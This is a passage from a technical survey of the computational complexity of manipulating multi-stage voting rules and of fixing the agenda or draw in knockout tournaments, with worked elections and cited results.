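Under Copeland + cup, *c* can also win by beating a weaker candidate, *a*, in the run-off. The coalition can help *a* by ranking it above the rival who beats *c*, while still ranking *c* first. Plurality counts only first places, so to help *a* win under plurality, some members must rank *a* first, and each of those ballots also counts for *a* against *c* in the run-off.

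The coalition therefore needs enough members to rank a first for a to qualify, but not so many that a beats c. a does not qualify if all members rank c first, and it beats c if they all rank a first. With unequal weights, dividing the members within these limits can be as hard as PARTITION.

Maximin causes the same conflict when a's worst contest is against c, because a can then raise its score only by taking votes from c. In the published election for maximin + plurality, with K = 11, voters outside the coalition have weights of 66 for b > c > a, 22 for a > b > c and 22 for a > c > b. Candidate a needs 22 first places from the coalition to win under plurality. If more than 22 of the coalition's votes rank a above c, a also overtakes c under maximin.

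The paper omits some proofs, including those for maximin combined with Copeland, the cup or Bucklin. The following election, which is not from the paper, covers all three combinations.

| Weight | In general | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2K − 3 | b > a > c |
| 45 | 4K + 1 | b > c > a |
| 24 | 2K + 2 | a > b > c |

The coalition's weights are again 14, 12, 10 and 8. Candidate c has at most 44 votes against b, so its maximin score cannot exceed 44, while b's is at least 64. Since b also beats c, c can win only if maximin elects a and c beats a in the run-off.

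If coalition members with a total weight of 22 vote a > c > b and the rest vote c > a > b, a has a maximin score of 65 and b has 64. Candidate c beats a by 67 to 65. If the weight ranking a above c falls to 20 or less, a's score drops to 63 at most and b wins under maximin. If it rises to 24 or more, a beats c. Since all the weights are even, 22 is the only total that avoids both outcomes.

With an equal split, the candidates form a cycle, which Copeland settles in favour of c. The cup with the agenda ((a,b),c) also elects c, because a beats b and then loses to c. Bucklin elects c too, because no candidate has a majority of first places and c is in the top two on more than half the ballots. The coalition's task is the same under all three rules.

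### Combinations easier or harder than both parts

In the table, many pairs of easy rules have a hard combination. Narodytska and colleagues also constructed two pairs of artificial rules to show that no simple principle connects the difficulty of a combination with that of its parts. One is the pair described earlier, in which two hard rules have an easy combination. The other consists of two easy rules whose combination is NP-hard.

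Both constructions encode a logic problem in the ballots. Each clause lists three variables, and the question is whether some assignment makes exactly one variable in each clause true. The candidates are the variables and two special candidates, 0 and −1. A ballot that ranks 0 first represents a clause, made up of the next three variable candidates. A ballot that ranks −1 first represents an assignment, in which the variables ranked between −1 and 0 are true and the rest are false.

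In the hard combination, rule X elects −1 if some assignment ballot makes at least one variable true in every clause. Rule Y elects −1 if some assignment ballot makes at most one variable true in every clause. Otherwise each rule elects 0. A voter who wants −1 to win can manipulate X by making every variable true and Y by making every variable false.

But if most voters rank 0 above −1, −1 would lose a run-off and has to win under both rules. A single manipulator then needs an assignment with exactly one true variable in every clause, and finding one is NP-hard. The proof requires a single manipulator because two could split the task, with one making every variable true and the other making every variable false.

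Elkind and Erdélyi, in *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, found similar examples for another way of combining rules. Their voter knows only that the organisers will use some rule from a list, and wants c to win under every rule on it. They pair the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, with a rule that elects whoever follows that winner on a fixed list of candidates. Manipulation is NP-complete for each rule alone but trivial for the pair, because the two rules never elect the same candidate and so the answer is always no.

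Under Elkind and Erdélyi's definition, familiar rules do not produce such surprises for a single voter. The greedy algorithm for Copeland also works for any list made up of Copeland, maximin and rules that award points for each place on the ballot. The voter fills each place with a candidate who would not overtake c under any rule on the list.

Condorcet status can make a hard rule easy to manipulate in this setting. Elkind and Erdélyi pair Copeland with a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares everyone tied. For c to be the only winner under both rules, it must be the Condorcet winner, so a coalition needs only to rank c first and check whether c wins all its pairwise contests. Manipulation of Copeland alone by two voters is NP-complete for most values of α when the number of candidates is unlimited.

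### How far the hardness reaches

The NP-complete entries in the table require members with different weights, since a coalition of equal weights can still try every joint ballot.

As with PARTITION, unequal weights add little difficulty if they are small. The winner depends only on the total weight behind each of the six rankings, so the coalition can go through its members one at a time and list every set of six totals it can reach. If its total weight is W, the list has at most "W + 5 choose 5" entries, as many as for W voters of weight 1. For a total weight of 44, that is 1,906,884. The four members in the examples can instead try every assignment of rankings, since there are only 6^4 = 1,296. Both methods become impractical only when the coalition has many members and their weights have many digits.

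The outside ballots must also leave very little room for error. In the plurality + cup election, suppose the voters with the ballot b > c > a have a weight of 88 instead of 99. Candidate a then needs only 11 more first places to catch b, and c can still beat a if at most 16 of the coalition's weight ranks a first. A coalition with weights of 16, 14, 10 and 4 cannot be split equally, but it can elect c if the member of weight 14 votes a > c > b and the others vote c > a > b. The members still have to cast different ballots, but many coalitions could find a suitable division by trial and error.

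Weights matter indirectly even in elections where every voter has one vote. Conitzer and colleagues show that if weighted manipulation is hard, then evaluating a candidate's chances is also hard in an election with equal weights where the votes are uncertain and some voters' choices depend on one another.

With equal weights and an unlimited number of candidates, a single voter can manipulate any combination of two rules that award points for each place, such as plurality + Borda, in polynomial time. Narodytska and colleagues give a method that tries every possible run-off opponent for c and every pair of places for the two candidates. For each choice, it tries to fit the other candidates into the remaining places so that none overtakes c under one rule or the opponent under the other. This is a matching problem with a known fast algorithm. Under the same conditions, manipulation by one voter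 is NP-hard when plurality or Borda is combined with the single transferable vote.

An approximate answer may be enough in practice. In their preprint, Narodytska and colleagues tested plurality + Borda on randomly generated elections to estimate how many extra voters a coalition would need to elect c. Their algorithm first searches for a way to make c win under one rule, then for a rival who could win under the other and lose the run-off. With four candidates, where they could also calculate the true minimum, it used on average 0.15 to 0.26 more voters than necessary. An algorithm designed for Borda alone did worse as the elections grew. With 32 candidates and 32 voters ranking them at random, it needed 3.96 manipulators on average, compared with 2.88 for the algorithm that also took account of c's run-off opponent.

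## Rules applied one after another

The run-off combination X + Y applies both rules to the full list of candidates, so c can reach the run-off through either one. In other procedures, the first rule removes some of the candidates and the second chooses among the rest, so c must survive the first and win under the second. The coalition's ballots then affect both which rivals c faces under the second rule and how c does against them.

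Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *Manipulating Two Stage Voting Rules*, note that X + Y is a special case of such a sequence if both rules elect the majority's choice between two candidates. The first stage keeps the winners of X and Y, and the second is a majority vote between them. They also show that, as with X + Y, the difficulty of the parts does not determine the difficulty of the whole, since all eight combinations of easy and hard for the two parts and the whole occur with weighted coalitions.

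### A pre-round of pairwise contests

In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed adding a preliminary round that makes many voting rules harder to manipulate. Officials pair the candidates, and the loser of each pairwise contest drops out. If the number of candidates is odd, one gets a bye. The original rule then chooses among the survivors, using the same ballots with the eliminated candidates deleted.

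Adding this pre-round before a cup only adds another round to the knockout, so manipulation stays easy. Manipulation becomes NP-hard when the pre-round comes before plurality, Borda or maximin, even for a single voter with one vote who knows the pairings and all the other ballots. Without the pre-round, that voter can manipulate any of these three rules in polynomial time.

The proof encodes a logic problem in the pairings. Suppose the clauses are "X or Y" and "not-X or not-Y". The election has a candidate for each of X, not-X, Y and not-Y, a candidate s for the first clause and a candidate t for the second. The other voters cast these ballots:

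- 10 voters: c, then the four variable candidates, then s and t
- 8 voters: s > t, then the variable candidates, then c
- 8 voters: t > s, then the variable candidates, then c
- 4 voters: X and Y, then s, then not-X and not-Y, then t > c
- 4 voters: not-X and not-Y, then t, then X and Y, then s > c

In the pre-round, X meets not-X and Y meets not-Y. Where the list leaves the order open, the voters are split so that both contests are tied. The manipulator therefore decides who survives in each pair, and can do so separately because no candidate belongs to two pairs. Candidates c, s and t each meet a dummy candidate whom everyone ranks at the bottom. The table shows the first places in the plurality stage if the manipulator ranks c first.

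| Surviving variable candidates | c | s | t | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and not-Y | 11 | 8 | 8 | c |
| not-X and Y | 11 | 8 | 8 | c |
| X and Y | 11 | 8 | 12 | t |
| not-X and not-Y | 11 | 12 | 8 | s |

If no candidate from a clause survives, four ballots pass to that clause's candidate, who then overtakes c. So c wins exactly when the survivors make every clause true.

Candidate c loses to each of the six other real candidates by 24 to 11 but still wins in two of the four cases, so Condorcet status does not determine the winner here. Candidate c beats only the dummies, but it has to face only one of them to win.

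### Drawing the pairings later

Conitzer and Sandholm get still harder problems by changing when the draw takes place.

| When officials draw the pairings | Manipulation by one voter |
|---|---|
| Before the vote | NP-hard |
| After the vote | #P-hard |
| In stages, alternating with the vote | PSPACE-hard |

The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting is at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists, and can be much harder. For example, a computer can quickly find a way to pair the members of two equal groups so that every pair is compatible, but counting all such ways is #P-complete.

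When the draw takes place after the vote, the voter asks whether c's probability of winning can reach a given level. Suppose the other candidates are w, x, y and z, and c can win the second stage only if exactly y and z have been eliminated. Candidate c loses to both of them, so it needs the bye, and w and x must eliminate y and z. If w and x each beat both y and z, two of the 15 possible draws give this result, so c wins with probability 2/15. If x instead beats only z, w must meet y, and the probability is 1/15.

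In the general construction, the number of draws that suit c equals the number of ways to match two groups of k candidates, so calculating c's probability means counting these matchings. With 21 candidates, there are already about 13.7 billion draws.

This result protects an election less than one might expect from its complexity class. In the elections used for the proof, the margins are so large that no single ballot can change c's chances, so although the voter cannot easily calculate those chances, knowing them would not change how the voter votes.

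When the draw and the vote alternate, the voter has difficult choices to make. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

In this version, officials settle part of the draw by lot, ask every voter about one pair of candidates, then repeat these steps for the rest of the draw. In the proof, each draw sets one variable in a logic problem to true or false, and each of the manipulator's answers sets another. The manipulator needs a plan that responds to every possible draw and makes it likely enough that all the problem's clauses are true. Officials ask all voters the same questions, in an order that does not depend on the answers, so nobody learns anything about the other ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm concede that the procedure is complicated.

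All three results require the number of candidates to grow, but they need neither a coalition nor unequal weights.

### Other rules as the first stage

Elkind and Lipmaa's *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation* (2005) generalised the design. Their hybrids run one rule for k steps and then apply a second rule to the surviving candidates. One step of a cup is one round, so a hybrid that begins with a single cup step has the pre-round design. One step of plurality, Borda or maximin removes the candidate with the lowest score, using the scores from the original count throughout.

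A single voter with equal weight finds the following hybrids NP-hard to manipulate, for suitable values of k:

- the single transferable vote, followed by plurality, Borda, maximin or a cup
- any of those four, followed by the single transferable vote
- Borda or maximin, followed by plurality
- Borda or maximin, followed by Borda

The proof for Borda followed by plurality works much like the one for the pre-round. Many minor candidates are tied in the first stage, and the manipulator's ranking decides which of them survive. The survivors keep first-place votes that would otherwise pass to c's strongest rivals. To hold back all these rivals, the manipulator must solve a covering problem, choosing K sets from a list so that together they contain every element.

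A hybrid that starts with plurality stays easy to manipulate if the second rule is plurality, Borda, maximin or a cup. Only the voter's first place counts in the first stage, so with m candidates there are at most m possible sets of survivors. For each set, the voter solves the second rule's manipulation problem. But if plurality removes one candidate at a time, with a recount after each step, the result is the single transferable vote, which is NP-hard to manipulate.

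Elkind and Lipmaa object that a pairwise pre-round can distort the result. It can even elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Suppose seven voters cast these ballots, with two dummy candidates at the bottom:

- 3 voters: x > y > z > v
- 2 voters: v > z > x > y
- 2 voters: z > v > x > y

If x meets z in the pre-round while y and v meet the dummies, z eliminates x by 4 to 3. Candidate y then wins the plurality vote with three first places to two each for z and v, even though all seven voters prefer x to y. Borda followed by plurality can avoid this defect with suitable tie-breaking and is still NP-hard to manipulate.

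These hybrids use no randomness, so the problem stays in NP and cannot become #P-hard or PSPACE-hard unless widely held conjectures about these classes are false.

### Looking for a Condorcet winner first

Another kind of sequence elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise applies a scoring rule to all the candidates. Narodytska and Walsh prove that when the second rule is plurality, manipulation by a weighted coalition is NP-complete for three candidates, although plurality alone is easy to manipulate.

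Suppose outside voters with total weight 22 vote a > b > c, and others with total weight 22 vote b > a > c. The coalition's four members have weights 7, 6, 5 and 4. If they all rank c first, every candidate has 22 first places and c wins the tie. But a and b each beat c by 44 to 22, so if either also beats the other, it is the Condorcet winner and plurality never applies. To elect c, the coalition must therefore make a and b tie, with members of total weight 11 ranking a above b and the rest ranking b above a.

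Candidate c is the Condorcet loser here, so c could not win under Copeland + cup. With a Condorcet test followed by plurality, this is the only hard case for three candidates. If c instead loses only to a, then b cannot be the Condorcet winner, and the coalition only has to stop a from beating b. All members can vote c > b > a and check whether c has enough first places to win under plurality.

*Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* shows that a weighted coalition can easily determine whether it can make c the Condorcet winner, for any number of candidates. It concludes that the only possible obstacle to manipulating a Condorcet-consistent rule is how the rule chooses when there is no Condorcet winner. In the example above, the coalition faces another obstacle, since it may find it hard to ensure that no rival is the Condorcet winner, even though plurality is easy to manipulate.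 Fitzsimmons and colleagues point out that the first stage of the example's rule is NP-complete to manipulate on its own.

Black's procedure, which uses Borda as the second rule, is also NP-hard for weighted coalitions to manipulate with three candidates, but for a different reason. In the election used to show that Copeland is hard, the outside ballots are a > b > c and b > a > c, with weight 11 each. Borda gives a and b 33 points each from these ballots and c none. The coalition can give c at most 44 points, by ranking it first on every ballot. To keep a and b from passing 44, the coalition must split its second places equally by weight, 11 to a and 11 to b.

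Narodytska and Walsh use the same kind of argument, starting from the election Conitzer and colleagues used to prove Borda hard to manipulate. They add equal numbers of the ballots a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, which give every candidate the same number of points but create a majority cycle. Here, a weight of 45 for each added ballot is enough to make a beat b, b beat c and c beat a whatever the coalition does. Everyone then knows c's Condorcet status in advance, but the coalition still has to solve PARTITION.

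The next table compares the rules for three candidates, assuming that every coalition member ranks c first.

| c's own contests | Copeland + cup (α < 1) | Condorcet, then plurality | Black's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats both | c wins | c wins | c wins |
| Beats one, loses to the other | Test one ballot | Test one ballot | NP-hard |
| Loses to both | c cannot win | NP-hard | c cannot win |

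If voters have equal weights and the number of candidates can grow, a single manipulator can decide how to vote under Black's procedure with a version of the greedy algorithm for Copeland. The manipulator tries candidates with low Borda scores first and rejects any who would overtake c or become the Condorcet winner.

For example, suppose two voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a and one ranks c > a > b. Once the manipulator ranks c first, c has 6 Borda points, a has 5 and b has 6. The manipulator then tries a in second place. This raises a to 6 points, but a still loses to c, so a can stay second. The ballot c > a > b creates a majority cycle and gives all three candidates 6 points, and c wins the tie. With two manipulators, the problem is NP-hard, as it is for Borda alone.

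These results concern a coalition trying to elect c against the outside votes. If c would win under sincere voting, a stronger form of Condorcet status can protect it. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* calls c a "resistant Condorcet winner" if, for any two rivals d and e, more than half the voters rank c above both. Voters who would gain from electing d instead of c are outside this majority, so c still beats both d and e whatever they report. No coalition can therefore gain by replacing c under Black's procedure, Copeland, the cup or any other Condorcet-consistent rule.

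### New ballots for the second stage

French presidential elections use plurality with a run-off between the two leading candidates, and voters cast new ballots in the second round. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) notes that reusing the first ballots would give the same result if everyone votes sincerely, but that it rules out some manipulations. With new ballots, a coalition can help a weak opponent into the run-off and then vote against that opponent.

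Narodytska and Walsh give a family of elections where this changes the answer. In one of them, the outside ballots are as follows.

| Weight | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 22 | a > b > c |
| 22 | b > a > c |
| 11 | b > c > a |
| 22 | c > a > b |

The coalition's weights are again 7, 6, 5 and 4, and b drops out if all three candidates tie. Candidate c cannot beat b, so it needs a run-off against a. On the outside ballots, a and c have 22 first places each and b has 33, so the coalition must give a and c 11 each. If these ballots also count in the run-off, a beats c by 55 to 44. If the coalition can vote again, all its members support c, so c wins by 55 to 44. For this family of elections, the problem is trivial without new ballots, because c can never win, but as hard as PARTITION with them.

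New ballots can also make the problem easier. In another of their families, there is a fourth candidate, d, whom c can beat by a single vote, and only with the whole coalition's support. For K = 11, the outside ballots are:

- Weight 44: c > a > b > d
- Weight 44: a > b > d > c
- Weight 43: b > c > d > a
- Weight 22: b > d > c > a
- Weight 64: d > b > c > a

The coalition's weights are 14, 12, 10 and 8. If the member of weight 8 votes for d in the first round and the others vote for c, then c (80 first places) and d (72) reach the run-off ahead of b (65) and a (44). All four members then vote for c, who wins by 131 to 130. If members cannot change their ballots between rounds, d keeps the support of the member of weight 8 and wins. The coalition must then get c into a run-off against a instead, by giving exactly half its weight to a and half to c.

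In these elections, c's pairwise results show which opponent c needs to face in the run-off, but not whether the coalition can get that opponent there. Over all three-candidate elections, manipulating plurality with a run-off is NP-hard for weighted coalitions, with or without new ballots.

The same is true of Black's procedure, because the coalition may have to solve the Borda problem in the second stage. When voters have equal weights, one manipulator can still find the ballots in polynomial time, but two still face an NP-hard problem. New ballots do not help the coalition under a Condorcet test followed by plurality either. In the example above, the coalition must still make a and b tie in the first stage.

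Voting again also lets people use what they learned from the first vote. In the five-voter example for Black's procedure, suppose a sixth voter knows nothing about the others and sincerely votes c > b > a. There is no Condorcet winner, and b leads with 7 Borda points. If officials publish the ballots and hold a new vote for the second stage, the sixth voter can switch to c > a > b and elect c. The same ballot would have worked from the start, but the voter couldn't have known that.

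### The same rule twice

In general elections in North Carolina and many districts of California, candidates who tie for first place under plurality go on to a second plurality vote. Fitzsimmons and colleagues study run-offs like this, which reuse the original voting rule. Weighted manipulation of plurality remains computationally easy, whether or not voters cast new ballots in the run-off, because coalition members do best to vote for their preferred candidate, c, in every round.

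Under the veto rule, the second round makes manipulation NP-complete even if all voters have equal weights. When a candidate is eliminated, each voter who ranked it last vetoes the candidate ranked just above it instead. The coalition must eliminate the right candidates in the first round so that c's rivals receive enough of these new vetoes, which is as hard as finding an exact cover.

An extra opponent in the run-off can help candidate c. Suppose each voter gives one point to every candidate in the top half of the ballot, rounding up if the number is odd. Two outside voters rank a > c > b > d and a > b > c > d. If a third votes c > d > b > a, then a and c tie with two points each, and a wins the run-off. If the third instead votes c > b > d > a, then b joins the tie. Each voter now gives points to two of the three remaining candidates, so a, b and c tie again and c shares the victory. Candidate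 a is the Condorcet winner in both cases. Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that adding a run-off to this rule makes manipulation NP-complete even for one voter.

Copeland-1 shows a similar effect with four candidates. A weighted coalition can compute a manipulation of this rule in polynomial time, but not when a run-off is added, unless P = NP. In the proof, c beats a, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats c, all by margins that the coalition cannot overturn. On the ballots from outside the coalition, b and c are tied, and d leads a by exactly the coalition's weight.

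If all members rank c first, c beats b and shares first place with d. But b then does not qualify for the run-off, and without b no candidate in it can beat d, so d wins. The coalition needs b to tie with c, so it must split its weight equally between ballots that rank c above b and ballots that rank b above c. Every member must also rank a above d so that those two tie. All four candidates then have two points and enter the run-off, where they tie again.

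With three candidates, a run-off adds no such difficulty to Copeland-1. If c ties for first place with a rival who beats it, each has one point. The rival's point comes from beating c, so the rival must have lost to the third candidate, who then also has one point and qualifies. All three tie again in the run-off.

### Two stages that use only majorities

A two-stage rule can also be easy to manipulate. *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (Yang, 2023) analyses a rule that Horan and Sprumont proposed in 2022. The rule takes the candidates in a fixed order and shortlists everyone who does not lose to any earlier candidate. The last candidate on the shortlist wins.

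A coalition of voters with equal weights needs to test only one ballot, however many candidates there are. This ballot ranks c first and the others in the fixed order. Yang proves this by starting from any successful ballots that rank c first and swapping neighbouring rivals who are out of order. Each swap helps the earlier rival against the later one. A candidate who lost to someone earlier in the order still loses to them, so nobody new joins the shortlist, and c stays on it because its own contests do not change.

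With three candidates, the argument from Condorcet status applies again. A Condorcet winner always wins. A Condorcet loser never wins, because if it comes first in the order, the candidate after it also makes the shortlist, and otherwise it loses to someone earlier. If c loses only to a and beats b, c can win only if b beats a and a comes last in the order. Anywhere else, a either keeps c off the shortlist or comes after c with nobody in between to eliminate a. The coalition should therefore vote c > b > a, as under Copeland + cup, but whether this works depends on the order of the candidates.

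## Who can win when someone chooses the agenda

In a cup, whoever sets the agenda may be able to decide the winner without changing any ballots. A chair who knows the result of every pairwise contest and wants c to win can look for an agenda under which c does. Voting theorists call this problem agenda control, and sports researchers call it tournament fixing. We assume throughout that no contest is tied.

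The chair cannot stop a Condorcet winner, who wins every match, or elect a Condorcet loser, who loses its first match. A candidate who wins under every agenda must be a Condorcet winner, because otherwise the chair could start with a match that the candidate loses. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) defines a Condorcet winner as a candidate who wins under every agenda. But a candidate who loses under every agenda may still beat some rivals, so it need not be a Condorcet loser.

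### The top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set of candidates who all beat everyone outside the set. It is unique because if two sets had this property and neither contained the other, a candidate only in the first and a candidate only in the second would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

Take three voters and four candidates:

- Voter 1: d > a > b > c
- Voter 2: a > b > c > d
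- Voter 3: b > c > d > a

Candidate a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats only d, and d beats only a. The top cycle contains all four, because c beats d, d beats a, a beats b and b beats c. Under the agenda (((a,b),d),c), a beats b, d beats a and c beats d, each by two votes to one. By choosing this agenda, the chair can get c elected even though all three voters prefer b to c.

If voter 2 swaps c and d, d beats c. Candidate c is now the Condorcet loser, the top cycle shrinks to a, b and d, and no agenda elects c. Adding a fifth candidate whom everyone ranks last would not let c win. Candidate c would beat the new candidate and no longer be the Condorcet loser, but it would still be outside the top cycle.

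Only members of the top cycle can win, whatever the shape of the tree. A member can lose only to another member, so at least one member remains in the cup after every match. Conversely, if c is in the top cycle, the chair can build an agenda under which c wins.

1. Assign to c every candidate it beats.
2. Assign each remaining candidate to someone already on the list who beats it. Repeat until nobody remains.
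3. Let each candidate first play those assigned to it, one after another, and then play the candidate to whom it is assigned.

In the example, d goes to c, a goes to d and b goes to a, which gives the agenda above. Step 2 can't get stuck. If it did, each remaining candidate would beat c and everyone else on the list, so the top cycle would lie within the remaining candidates, who do not include c. With m candidates, the chair needs to check each of the m(m − 1)/2 contests only a fixed number of times.

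*Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) cites a 1986 result by Hervé Moulin that a single cycle runs through every member of the top cycle. This allows an even simpler agenda, in which one new candidate enters in each round. The candidates outside the top cycle play first. The members then enter in reverse order along the cycle, ending with c, and each member beats the current survivor on entering.

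### Balanced draws

Such agendas are often lopsided. In the example, c plays one match while b would have to win three. Most knockouts are balanced, which means that if m is a power of two, the winner has to beat log₂ m different opponents. Candidate c beats only one rival, so it can't win a balanced cup with four candidates under any of the three possible draws.

| Draw | Finalists | Winner |
|---|---|---|
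| ((a,b),(c,d)) | a and c | a |
| ((a,c),(b,d)) | a and b | a |
| ((a,d),(b,c)) | d and b | b |

The number of possible draws grows quickly with the number of players, reaching about 2.3 × 10^177 for the 128 players in the men's singles at Wimbledon. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2018) proved in *Fixing balanced knockout and double elimination tournaments* that deciding whether any draw elects a given candidate is NP-complete. They first published the result in 2014, after several earlier papers had listed the question as open.

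The proof translates a logic problem into a draw. Each clause has up to three literals, and each literal, such as X or not-X, appears at most twice. The chair's favourite beats exactly as many candidates as there are rounds, so to win it must meet all of them, and each must survive until the right round. This requirement divides the draw into sections of 16 candidates, each with a prescribed winner.

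The rounds after that leave the chair no choice. Suppose the four section winners are numbered 1 to 4, and 1 is the favourite. Candidate 1 beats 2 and 3, candidate 3 beats 4, and the higher number wins every other contest. The favourite wins only if it meets 2 while 3 meets 4. Under either other pairing, it loses to 4.

The first four rounds encode the logic problem. Each variable X has a group of 18 candidates, two more than a section can hold. Six of them are tokens, three for X and three for not-X. The prescribed winner can get through only if two tokens for the same literal move to another section, and that literal then counts as true. The other groups have 14 candidates each and take in two tokens. These groups include a candidate for each clause, who must beat a token in the first round and can beat only tokens for the literals in its clause. Spare places accept any token. The chair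 can therefore fill every section correctly if and only if some assignment makes all the clauses true.

If match results are uncertain, the chair may want the draw that gives c the best chance of winning. Aziz and colleagues point out that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this chance to within any fixed factor. Such an algorithm could tell a chance of zero from a positive one, which would solve the original problem.

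The computational difficulty hardly matters for small cups. With m candidates, the fastest known algorithms take about 2^m steps, ignoring a polynomial factor. This is 65,536 steps for 16 candidates, but about 3.4 × 10^38 for 128.

### When a balanced draw is easy to fix

A king is a candidate who, for every rival, beats either that rival or someone who beats that rival. Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved in 2010 that if a king beats at least half of all the candidates, the chair can always find, in polynomial time, a draw for a balanced cup that makes the king win.

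Let c be such a king. The chair fills the first round as follows.

1. Pair candidates whom c beats with candidates who beat c, so that c's victim wins each match. Continue until no further pair of this kind is possible.
2. Give c an opponent from among its remaining victims. There is always one, because c has more victims than conquerors.
3. Pair the others within their own group, and pair any two left over with each other.

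Suppose a rival who beats c survives this round. The chair did not use that rival in step 1, so everyone who could have played it there beat another opponent instead. Some victim of c who beats the rival is therefore still in the cup, and c is still a king. The number of c's victims falls by at most half, allowing for rounding, so c still beats at least half of the field. The chair can repeat the method until c wins.

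Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, use this result to show that every Copeland winner can win under some balanced draw. If m is even, the average number of wins is (m − 1)/2, so a Copeland winner has at least m/2. It must also be a king, because a rival who beat it and every candidate it beats would have at least one more win. In the four-candidate example, the Copeland winners, a and b, are the only candidates who can win a balanced cup.

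Kim and Vassilevska Williams proved that deciding whether the chair can make a king win is NP-complete for kings who beat only a quarter of the candidates. The chair can still always make c win if c is a superking, meaning that everyone who beats c loses to at least log₂ m of the candidates c beats. Kim and colleagues show that the chair can also succeed when some rivals of c meet one of these conditions and other rivals meet another.

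Upsets give the chair more opportunities. Suppose the candidates have a fixed order of strength and the weaker one wins each contest with a small probability p. Kim and colleagues prove that if p is at least a constant times (ln m)/m, then almost certainly every candidate, even the weakest, can win some balanced draw. A much smaller p would not be enough, because the weakest candidate needs log₂ m wins. *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* (2021) describes one way to build a draw that a chosen candidate c wins. The chair picks log₂ m candidates whom c beats and puts each in a separate section where that candidate is a superking. These candidates win their sections and then lose to c, one in each round.

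Sporting events often restrict the draw by keeping the strongest players, or seeds, apart until the later rounds. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) proves that the chair's problem is still NP-complete under this restriction, both for any constant number of seeds and when half of the players are seeds.

### Results from 2026

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament*, show that the chair can solve the problem efficiently if c beats few candidates or if few candidates beat c. The first case is easier because the number of candidates c beats limits how many rounds c can win. For example, if c beats only four others, c can win at most four rounds, and so can win the cup only if it has no more than 16 candidates.

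Wang and colleagues consider the case where only k candidates beat c. They prove that if k is smaller than the number of rounds and c can win at all, c can win under a draw in which every round eliminates at least one of those k until none remain. The chair can therefore concentrate on the matches that eliminate them. The running time is polynomial in m for any fixed k, so the cup may be large.

*The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves, however, that the problem stays NP-hard even if removing one pairwise result would break every cycle through c. The proof starts with any cup of n candidates and a favourite f, then adds c and 3n − 1 others whom c beats. The original candidates all beat c and the newcomers, except that one newcomer, t, beats f. Candidate c can win only if the original candidates play one another until f alone is left and t then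 knocks f out. Finding a draw that lets c win is therefore as hard as finding one that lets f win the original cup.

In August 2026 the same team presented a conference paper that left open whether the problem becomes easy when there are no cycles among the candidates who beat c and none among those c beats. Their later version proves that the problem is still NP-complete under this restriction. If, in addition, c is a king and every candidate who beats it has fewer than twice as many wins as c, the chair can always find a balanced draw that elects c. If one of those candidates has exactly twice as many wins, there may be no such draw.

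Liu and colleagues also found a counterexample to a 2015 lemma that guaranteed a win for a king c if c beats enough candidates who could eliminate those that beat c. In their election, c beats x, y and z, and loses to d, e, f and g.

| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| c | x, y, z |
| x | y, z, f, g |
| y | z, e |
| z | d |
| d | c, e, f, g, x, y |
| e | c, f, g, x, z |
| f | c, g, y, z |
| g | c, y, z |

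Every candidate that beats c loses to one that c beats, so c is a king, and the lemma's numerical condition holds. But c needs three wins, so it must meet x, y and z. Its opponent in the final has to come through a section with three of the four candidates that beat c. Neither y nor z can, because each beats only one of the four. Nor can x, because any three of the four include d or e, and d wins x's section if it is there, while e wins it otherwise. So c would face one of the four in the final and lose. No balanced draw elects c, because the chair can have any one of the four eliminated, but not all of them in the available rounds.

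### When every voter looks ahead

Committee members may vote on one match at a time instead of submitting rankings in advance. If they know the agenda and one another's preferences, they can work out what each result would lead to. They start with the final, where nobody gains by voting against their real preference, and reason back to the first match. This is backward induction, and voting theorists call the resulting behaviour sophisticated voting. Unlike the coalitions in earlier sections, the voters here all act strategically, and each acts alone.

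Consider the three-voter cycle from the beginning, in which a beats c, c beats b and b beats a:

- Voter 1: a > c > b
- Voter 2: c > b > a
- Voter 3: b > a > c

Under the agenda ((a,b),c), b wins the first match if everyone votes sincerely, and then loses to c. If the voters look ahead, they see that a would beat c in the final but b would lose to c, so the first vote is in effect a choice between a and c. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to c, so voter 3 votes for a in the first match even though b is their favourite, and a wins the cup.

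| Agenda | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ((a,b),c) | c | a |
| ((a,c),b) | b | c |
| ((b,c),a) | a | b |

When the voters look ahead, the winner changes from the candidate who sits out the first match to the one who beats that candidate. No agenda elects c in both columns, so a chair who wants c to win must know whether the voters look ahead.

A Condorcet winner still wins under every agenda. If it reaches the final, it wins, because a majority prefers it to its opponent. Suppose that it will also win the cup if it is still in after some earlier match. If that match is between two other candidates, the result doesn't affect who wins the cup. If the Condorcet winner is playing, the voters are choosing between it and some other eventual winner, so a majority votes for it. The same reasoning applies to each match back to the first. A Condorcet loser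 can't win under any agenda, because it would lose the final.

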